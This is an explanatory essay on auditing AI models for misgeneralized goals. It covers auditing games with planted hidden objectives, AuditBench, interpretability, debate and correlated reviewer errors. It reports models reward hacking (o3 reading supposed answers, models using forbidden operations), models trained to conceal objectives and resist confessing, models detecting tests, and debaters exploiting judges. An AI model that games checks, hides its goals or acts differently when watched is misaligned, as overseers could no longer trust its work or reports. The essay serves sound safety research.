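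A sincere model should also behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is watching. This is getting harder to check, because models increasingly suspect that they are in a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo found clear signs of this suspicion in 22.1 percent of samples from GPT-5.5, 17.3 percent from an early version of GPT-5.4, and 11.7 percent from an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

None of these methods can estimate how common sincere failures are, because people apply them only to failures they have noticed. Greenblatt questioned the model about the machines because they did not work. Nobody investigates a flaw that the model, its reviewers and its user all miss, so accounts of models in use probably overstate the proportion of failures that the model knew about.

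Even when people notice a failure, they sometimes cannot tell whether the model was cheating or made an honest mistake. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrongly assumed that someone had supplied the answers to a set of programming problems, and it wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, because cheating in training had probably taught the model to do it, but acknowledged that it might not really be cheating when there were no answers to find. Another task allowed models to use only a few operations. They often used forbidden ones and got very high scores, because the scoring program was poor at catching this. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for a better score or had simply forgotten it, and the code would have been the same in either case.

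## Testing for the wrong goal instead of for dishonesty

Researchers can test for a wrong goal by building situations in which that goal and the intended one would lead to different choices. This works whatever the model believes about its goal, because researchers observe its choices and do not need to question it.

### Making rival goals disagree

Suppose an auditor wants to know what goal the fictional research assistant is pursuing. During the assistant's training, the chatbots became more honest, scored higher on benchmarks, and admitted doubt more often. The assistant might have learned to pursue any of these outcomes, so the auditor designs choices that force it to favor one over another. Each choice is between two ways of training a chatbot, and the auditor accurately tells the assistant what each method does.

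In the first choice, method A raises the score by 20 points and makes the chatbot say it is unsure much more often, but the chatbot keeps inventing checks on long assignments. Method B raises the score by only 5 points and barely changes how often the chatbot says it is unsure, but stops most of the invented checks. In the second choice, neither method changes the chatbot's behavior on long assignments. Method A raises the score by 20 points, while method B raises it by 5 and makes the chatbot say it is unsure even about things it knows.

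| If the assistant's goal is | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A more honest chatbot | B | A |
| A higher score | A | A |
| More admissions of doubt | A | B |

An auditor who offered only the first choice could not tell whether an assistant's goal was a higher score or more admissions of doubt.

The assistant needs the figures because, without them, it could have the intended goal and still pick method A by misjudging the evidence. But the figures could also make it consider long assignments that it would ignore in its ordinary work. So even if it picks method B, it might still go by the score when nobody points out the conflict.

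Models are inconsistent, so the auditor should offer many such choices. Suppose an assistant that wants honest chatbots picks the higher score 10 percent of the time by mistake, and one that wants the score picks it 90 percent of the time. If the assistant picks the higher score in four of five conflicts, the result is

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 729

times as likely under the wrong goal as under the intended one.

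The goal a system actually learned can also fall between the goals on the list. Shah and colleagues trained a shield-collecting agent on short episodes. It still collected too many shields once the monsters were gone, but it did not always prefer shields to apples.

### Goals nobody has thought of

Testing more choices of the same kind will not expose a wrong goal if it leads to the same choices as the intended goal every time. DeepMind's Gopher was given ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknowns, and it also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Only an expression with no unknowns revealed that it had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

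Many conditions stay fixed during training without anyone deciding that they should. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. A system can also change these conditions itself. In another of their simulated worlds, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

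Researchers can look for goals that training left unsettled without first guessing what they are. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to people whenever the models disagree, since disagreement would show that the training data didn't determine what to do. They warn that a system requiring unanimity might be too cautious to be useful. The method would also miss a wrong goal that all the models had learned.

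Another approach is to vary many features of a scenario and see which ones change a model's behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (2026) did this with 12 features and 23 models. Some features were relevant, such as oversight of the model's actions, while others, such as the date, should matter little. If an apparently irrelevant feature changed the research assistant's choices, that could point to a goal nobody had listed. However, such effects can be hard to interpret. When the researchers assigned models one of eight goals, the effects were more alike within a family of models than between families, but the researchers found little other pattern.

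A language model can also propose candidate goals. The method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gives one language model samples of another's answers from successive stages of training and asks it to name the objectives the other seems to be optimizing. For the research assistant, this method might propose both honesty and the score, since both rose throughout training. The auditor would still have to create cases where the two conflict.

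### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor often has no list of possible goals and has to investigate the model to find out what might be wrong. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could do this in an "auditing game". They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

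The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired it. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. The researchers left a few biases out of the further training to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only separate habits. The paper's replica, built from Llama 3.3 70B, exploited those biases too.

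AI agents later played the same game in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent working alone found the objective 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the agent might do worse on another model.

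Training documents that described the biases in plain words helped the search tool. It would not have that help with a misgeneralized goal. The research assistant's training data would contain cases in which chatbots became more honest while their scores rose, but no passage describing the wrong goal for a search to find.

The model in the game also knew something about its objective. Before the replica was trained in concealment, it could explain odd habits, such as giving a probability both as a percentage and as odds, by saying that reward models favoured them. After that training it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret. The researchers take the earlier admissions as proof that it knew its objective. But in their example, it described its habits only as side effects of biased training and did not say it was trying to exploit the biases. The replica also gave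 Cooney and colleagues false and contradictory answers, which is another reason for doubt.

Some auditing techniques draw out knowledge that a model withholds when it speaks as an assistant. When Marks and colleagues had the original model write the user's next message, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4 percent did. Both techniques essentially failed on the replica after its concealment training. They would also fail on a model that had never represented its goal in words, even if it concealed nothing.

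### AuditBench

AuditBench extends this kind of test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing its behaviour.

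The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could talk with the model it was auditing and write that model's system prompts, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives its success rates with some of those sets.

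| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
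| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best result is close to the 59 percent that Shenoy and colleagues reported for introspection adapters. The first three tools improved the agent's results over chat alone only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. Without those prompts, the agent never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

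Pushing models towards honesty worked worse than adding nothing. The models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

How well a model could describe its behaviour probably affected these results. In a post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training against confessing, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of prompts, compared with about 9 percent for those trained on conversations. The models trained on documents were also easier to audit. With text continuation, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on them, even after the stronger training against confessing. On models trained on conversations and then given the same stronger training, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

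A model with a misgeneralized goal would resemble the AuditBench models trained on conversations, since it would have learned its goal from examples and never read a description of it. Unlike them, it wouldn't have been trained not to confess. None of the 56 models has both features, so AuditBench doesn't measure how hard it would be to audit a model that sincerely doesn't see its goal as flawed.

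Some of the agent's successes did not depend on what the models knew. The agent reliably identified flattery through chat alone, because flattery appeared in ordinary answers. The research assistant's mistakes are harder to find because they appear only in certain situations. A tool that had the models write users' messages helped the agent discover the special treatment of Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confessing. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in their training. A similar tool might show an auditor which situations the research assistant's training had covered, and so which it had left out.

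The agent also missed behaviours after finding good evidence of them. One model wrote programs that merely reproduced the expected test results. An interpretability tool turned up references to competitive programming problems and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested whether the model was faking its solutions this way. The agent had to think of the right hypothesis, as does anyone designing a choice between rival goals.

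### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Researchers can also start from a behaviour and look for the training examples that produced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two methods. One searches the training data for text that matches the model's output. The other estimates how much each example influenced the model's parameters and predictions, so it can find influential examples that the model does not repeat word for word.

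*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applied a method of this kind to a flaw that nobody had planted. The researchers studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had released its training data. Without a list of what to look for, their method grouped the behaviours that had emerged in training, and a person picked out the worrying groups. One was a tendency to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distractor. The cause was contamination in the preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one labelled as better. Removing the examples the method identified reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent, and switching their labels instead reduced it by 78 percent.

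This is a stronger result for auditing than finding a behaviour researchers put there, but the flaw came from faulty feedback. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct, so there may be no bad examples to remove. An auditor who traced the research assistant's preference for the score would find cases in which the chatbot with the higher score really was more honest. The auditor might notice what these cases had in common, and the remedy would be to add cases in which the score was misleading.

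The answer can also depend on how researchers specify the behaviour, according to *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026). An auditor who asks which examples made the assistant choose method A might get a different list from one who asks which examples made it prefer A to B.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict the problems a dataset will cause before anyone trains a model on it. Given a model, a dataset and one of 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy or reward hacking, a forecaster estimates the chance that training will make that failure significantly more common. Frontier models did badly when asked directly for these estimates. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance, which is further evidence that a model's predictions about itself are a poor guide to how training will change it.

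The best forecaster had an AI agent read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each failure usually emerged and how often the AI model already showed it. The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 on stronger models and datasets it had not seen. The broad rating mattered most, since a dataset that strongly encouraged any one kind of misbehaviour tended to produce others too.

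Chen and colleagues measured most of this with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecaster's ratings to remove examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. Someone also has to name the failure before the forecaster can be used, and its most useful signal is corruption in the data. The research assistant's training data was not corrupt, so a careful reader might rate it as harmless.

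### Looking inside for the goal

Interpretability researchers can look for what is active in a model when it makes choices, instead of for signs that it disbelieves what it says. This could work even if the model believes what it says.

A common tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's activations into many features that ideally each correspond to a recognizable concept. In the replica of the auditing-game model, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model recommended films, used needless decimal places, quoted the populations of countries or encouraged people to vote. An auditor who saw the same feature active during such different behaviors could suspect a common cause without any admission from the model.

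The researchers are unsure whether this discovery would have led an auditing team to the objective. In the original Llama, the feature mainly responded to technical and scientific text, including chemistry vocabulary, so its usual meaning would have been a poor clue. It was also active on the documents describing the biases, which a model with a misgeneralized goal would never have read. Activity alone does not prove that a feature causes a habit. Suppressing the feature to see whether the habits stopped would be a better test.

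On AuditBench, tools that examined or altered the models' activations had mixed results. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. After the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. They helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this attitude in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a second model that describes activations in words.

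Comparing a model's activations before and after training can also show what the training changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent made this comparison and inferred the subject of the extra training much more accurately than it could by prompting the model. Training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of the model. A goal that a model picked up throughout its ordinary training might leave much less distinct traces.

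### Whether current assessments would detect a wrong goal

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the same UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as Bowkis and colleagues, describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent". These tests typically look for misconduct. In one of the institute's assessments, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The research assistant would also pass such a test, because it would be doing its best, but its report would still be wrong.

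A common criticism of these assessments is that models can tell when someone is testing them. *calibrating alignment evals* treats this as a pressing problem, and it is one when the model is scheming. It matters much less for a sincere model, which has no reason to behave differently in a test, so the criticism is weaker against tests that look for the goal itself.

The same post also questions how much a pass rate of, say, 97 percent shows about the smallest misalignment a test can detect, or about behaviour under slightly different conditions. This objection applies fully to sincere failures. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) adds that developers who test their own models tend to look for harms they have thought of themselves, and that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) object in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be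 Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that the best-known benchmarks score a model's outputs on fixed inputs. A misgeneralized goal can produce the right output on all of those inputs.

AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much a failed search should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects such behaviours 58 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 30 percent. At the 22 percent success rate for the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 44 percent. Both figures overstate the reassurance, because AuditBench's agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, while a real auditor would have to work out which of ten suspicions was correct.

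Training AI systems to design better tests could reproduce the weaknesses of existing tests. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that designs experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. Such experiments are hard to grade, so developers might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns what drives a model's behaviour. But that training only teaches the agent how models behave in those tests' settings. If the tests all used short factual questions, the agent could predict their results very well and still design an experiment that missed the chatbot's false claims on long assignments.

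Anthropic addresses the problem of coverage partly by running many more tests. One of its auditing agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, and it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted. In Claude 4 models, it also found unexpected behaviour that nobody had implanted. A person still has to read the many transcripts it marks as possibly concerning and decide which reveal a real fault. Insults or flattery are easier to recognise as faults than a poor choice of benchmark in an otherwise sound research report.

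## Checking the work when neither the model nor the reviewer sees the flaw

Anyone who retested the chatbot on long assignments would discover the error in the fictional research assistant's report, whatever the assistant believed. A reviewer who checks the work therefore doesn't need to work out what the model knows. But the check has to include something that the assistant left out. A reviewer who shares the assistant's belief that short factual questions are a good test of honesty will approve the report.

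### Tests the agents have not seen

One safeguard is to judge the work with a test that nobody used in producing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, researchers had teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce one alignment failure at a time in a small open model. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also held back a benchmark that the agents' instructions did not mention.

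The score on each visible benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(s − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the untrained model's score, s is the trained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore earned nothing.

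On all ten failures, the method that did best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld one. The researchers then used the withheld benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices with Petri, the automated testing tool, which had not been used in the selection. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the results did not generalize when agents had only one benchmark to improve, and the research assistant also relied on a single benchmark.

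A withheld test can still miss the same flaws as the visible ones. The researchers chose each withheld benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones with different material. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so a fix for one did not have to work on the other. When they could not find a separate benchmark for a failure, they split an existing one in two. Success therefore means that a fix works on new cases of a failure someone has already defined. The research assistant could pass a withheld test of short factual questions on a new subject.

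The study also includes a flaw that got past a check. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the methods they reported, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but each method passed because the check could not distinguish a fall from noise unless it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The ten falls together are much harder to dismiss as noise. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The real odds are less extreme because some cases shared a starting model, but a reviewer who looked at one method at a time would have missed the pattern.

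Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents succeeded in large part because they had frequent, reliable scores, which aren't available for an open question in alignment research. The researchers who ran the study point out that when a failure is new or rare, there may be no benchmark for agents to improve on.

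In an early trial of a harder task, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent for alignment on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This resembles the plan of using one AI to align the next, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

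### Experts who already know the problem

Open research questions rarely have a benchmark, but sometimes a person has already spent months on the same question and can review an agent's work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took a central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent built on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

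The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

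There is good evidence that the agents had been told what was wrong. Each could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its objections matched the experts'. The human reviewer and the AI reviewer of the personas paper both complained that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. In the other project, the AI reviewer wrote that the agent's failure to find an advantage with six hand-designed statistics did not show that none existed.

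The agents were open about this when they first submitted their papers, reporting that their own reviews amounted to a "weak reject" and listing what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

But the agents seem not to have understood how serious the flaws were. They responded to basic objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The AI reviews listed the worst problems alongside many minor ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool. An honest confession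 from such an agent might name every important flaw and still leave a reader thinking the paper was nearly good enough.

The AI reviewer's results may not show much skill either. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approaches. A run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures, but the researchers have not yet tested more recent models. The experts, who had the advantage of having done the research themselves, found the agents' errors easily, so the results do not show that such errors escape experts. Comparing agents with these experts can help developers decide how far to trust the agents on similar questions, but when the agents' research is new, no expert has already done it.

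### Giving the reviewer a critic

A reviewer who would miss a flaw alone might recognize it when someone else points it out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. The system that produced the work does not have to know about the flaw, because its opponent has a reason to look for it, but the opponent still has to find it.

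*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements, which could be the true or the false one.

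Even after the debate, more than four in ten choices were wrong. The experiment was also easier than reviewing research in an important way, because the researchers had assigned one debater the true statement. In a debate over the research assistant's report, nobody could tell the critic that the chatbot still invents checks.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, although the fall could be due to chance.

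Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, required the critic to find errors itself. One copy of a model solved a programming or logic problem, and another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution and argued for its verdict. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version without a critic, in which the first copy defended its solution. They measured the judge's success with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

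| Model that solves and criticizes | Judge | Gain from adding the critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without a critic | Judge did its own checking, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

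The percentages cover cases in which the judge reached the right verdict. With the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Adding the critic also made the judge less likely to check anything, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

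Adding rounds of debate after a single critique made no measurable difference. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a faulty solution rather than invented an objection to a good one. A sincere error could get through the same way if one copy of a model made it and a second copy failed to see it. Still, every model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, so a second copy can catch some errors the first missed.

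Elasky and colleagues worked only with problems whose answers a computer can check. They hope that critics could also expose hidden assumptions in research proposals, but they have not tested this.

Developers can use debate during training as well as afterwards. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

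### Splitting the work into parts

Reviewers could also divide a large question into smaller ones they can answer reliably. For the research assistant's report, they could use logs to establish whether the assistant trained the chatbot as described, ran the benchmark correctly and copied the right score. But deciding whether a higher score means a more honest chatbot is nearly as hard as answering the original question, and reviewers might not think to include it among the smaller ones.

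Bowkis and colleagues raise the same objection, since experts could disagree about parts of the work, such as whether an experiment on a model organism is relevant. Most existing proposals assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

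They also object to how reviewers put the answers back together. In a debate about a logical argument, the conclusion follows if every step holds. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities, which may depend on each other in ways nobody has noticed, as with the ten studies that shared an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles this satisfactorily. They suggest, among other things, having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could examine more closely. Developers would score the condensed version by how well another agent could use it to predict the original conclusions. However, if the original conclusions all shared an error, a version that scored well would preserve it.

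Work can also be wrong even when every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions to advanced science problems and gives the example of bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. A model can use bisection to solve a problem meant to test mathematical analysis without doing any analysis, and a reviewer who checks each step will find nothing wrong. When the researchers used a step-by-step checker to look for such shortcuts, only about 42 percent of the solutions it flagged contained one. The research assistant made a similar mistake when it correctly carried out each step of an unsuitable test.

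### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Another AI is a useful reviewer only if it does not share the mistakes of the AI whose work it checks. In Greenblatt's experience, misleading write-ups have fooled AI reviewers, which is one reason to doubt that they meet this condition. Studies of correlated errors suggest that models also tend to reach the same wrong answers independently.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

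Such a panel could still be useful if people investigated its disagreements instead of counting its votes. All 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6 percent of the questions, so people who investigated every dissent would have had a chance to correct almost all of the errors. But they would have had to review every question on which any model disagreed with the rest.

Correlation sharply reduces what each extra reviewer adds. If the errors of n equally good reviewers have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgements reduces random error only as much as averaging

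n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of Qwen3 models on one test, and 0.66 to 0.71 within panels of models from another developer, MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, ten reviewers are worth about 1.05 independent ones, and at 0.7 they are worth about 1.4. Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

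People make correlated errors too, but perhaps less so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the comparison supports the prediction by Bowkis and colleagues that research by AI agents will be more correlated than research by people.

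Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. This is probably because they have stopped making careless mistakes, so their remaining errors come from questions with a plausible wrong answer. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors either. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

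In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers gave three stronger language models the cases in which a cheap grading model had been confidently wrong. The median of their three verdicts repeated the cheap model's error in 82 of 83 cases. Some of this agreement could be due to errors in the labels used as correct answers. If the labels were right, paying for stronger reviewers would have corrected almost none of these errors.

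Discussion among reviewers can make their judgments worse. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges deliberated, a lone correct judge gave up the right answer more often than a lone incorrect judge adopted it. The effect reversed in more varied panels.

### Training on easier work

Developers could try to avoid these errors by training agents on tasks that people can check, hoping that the agents will also do well on tasks that people cannot check. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results about how well this works, even when researchers can check the harder tasks too.

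*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that models trained on easier data did not improve consistently on harder data, which challenges more positive results from 2024. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on easy problems also failed to carry their skill over to harder ones. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reported more encouraging results from models trained on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. Models that learned only from answers got much worse when the grids grew or had more boxes, but models that also learned from written reasoning did better.

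*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. Training on small problems usually helped with larger problems of the same form, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Moving from checkable research to judging a powerful new system seems more like a change of form than an increase in size. An agent that has learned to predict the results of experiments may therefore be no better at deciding which experiments matter.

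Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Checking whether skill has carried over to a hard task requires someone who can judge performance on that task, and researchers turned to easier tasks because nobody could. They see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict the result, or they could improve methods such as debate until people can judge the hard task. The second solution would make training on easier tasks depend on the methods it was meant to replace, although using those methods only for occasional checks might still take fewer resources than using them for all of the training.

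They also argue that models' ability to write well is weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Writing has no clear criteria, but people can recognize good writing, so developers can reward it directly. The skill therefore need not come from general judgement learned by training on many checkable tasks.

This kind of training can also cause the problem it is meant to solve. The research assistant learned the wrong goal from cases that experts had checked at length.

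### Testing the checks themselves

Researchers can test how well these methods work on hard questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people finished after a model's training data ends. Agents would receive the notes, code and records from partway through a project and continue it, and researchers would compare the agents' work with what the original team did. Kirgis and colleagues ran similar experiments, but their agents started with only the question.

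Another proposal uses tasks that an expert can judge but a novice cannot. Researchers treat the expert's verdict as the correct answer and measure how much closer novices get to it with the help of a critic or a debate. Such tests should include evidence with hidden connections, because Bowkis and colleagues expect existing methods to fail on it. They also suggest testing agents directly on predictions about events that depend on one another.

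In a third kind of test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This could help estimate how many natural errors, meaning those nobody planted, reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors and also 40 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 of them, and 10 remain. But if reviewers find natural errors only half as often, there were about 100, and 60 remain. Natural errors could well be harder to find, because training on human approval removes the ones that reviewers notice. The agent also knows about the errors it plants, and reviewers might pick up traces of that knowledge in the papers.

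These tests can only use questions that someone has already answered. A method could do well on them and still fail on a question about a system unlike any that people have studied.

Checking the work can catch a false report, whatever led the research assistant to write it. It is less useful for revealing the assistant's goal, because a single misjudged test and a settled preference for high scores can lead to the same report. If reviewers found the same error with one chatbot after another, they could then offer the assistant choices between rival goals. The table includes that method and questioning the model for comparison.

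| Method | What it requires | What the model may be unaware of | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld tests | A relevant test that nobody used in producing the work | That its output is wrong | The withheld test leaves out the same thing as the visible ones, or nobody has defined the failure |
| Experts who know the problem | People who have already done similar research | That its output is wrong, or how serious the flaws are | The research is new to everyone |
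| Critique and debate | A critic that finds more errors than the judge, and a judge that checks what the critic claims | That its output is wrong | The critic shares the mistake, or the judge defers to the critic |
| Splitting the work into parts | Parts that people can judge more reliably than the whole, and a sound way to combine them | That its output is wrong, if the error lies in one part | The overall approach is unsuitable, or the parts depend on each other in unnoticed ways |
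| Panels of models | Models that make different mistakes, or people to investigate each disagreement | That its output is wrong | All the models share a misconception |
| Training on easier tasks | Evidence that both the skill and the intended goal carry over | Nothing directly, since it aims to prevent errors | Nobody can judge the harder task |
| Choices between rival goals | A suspicion of what the wrong goal might be | That its goal is unwanted, or that it has the goal | The wrong goal is one that nobody thought of |
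| Questioning with a lie detector | A model that can describe its goal, and a detector that works | That its goal is unwanted | The model sincerely gives a false description |
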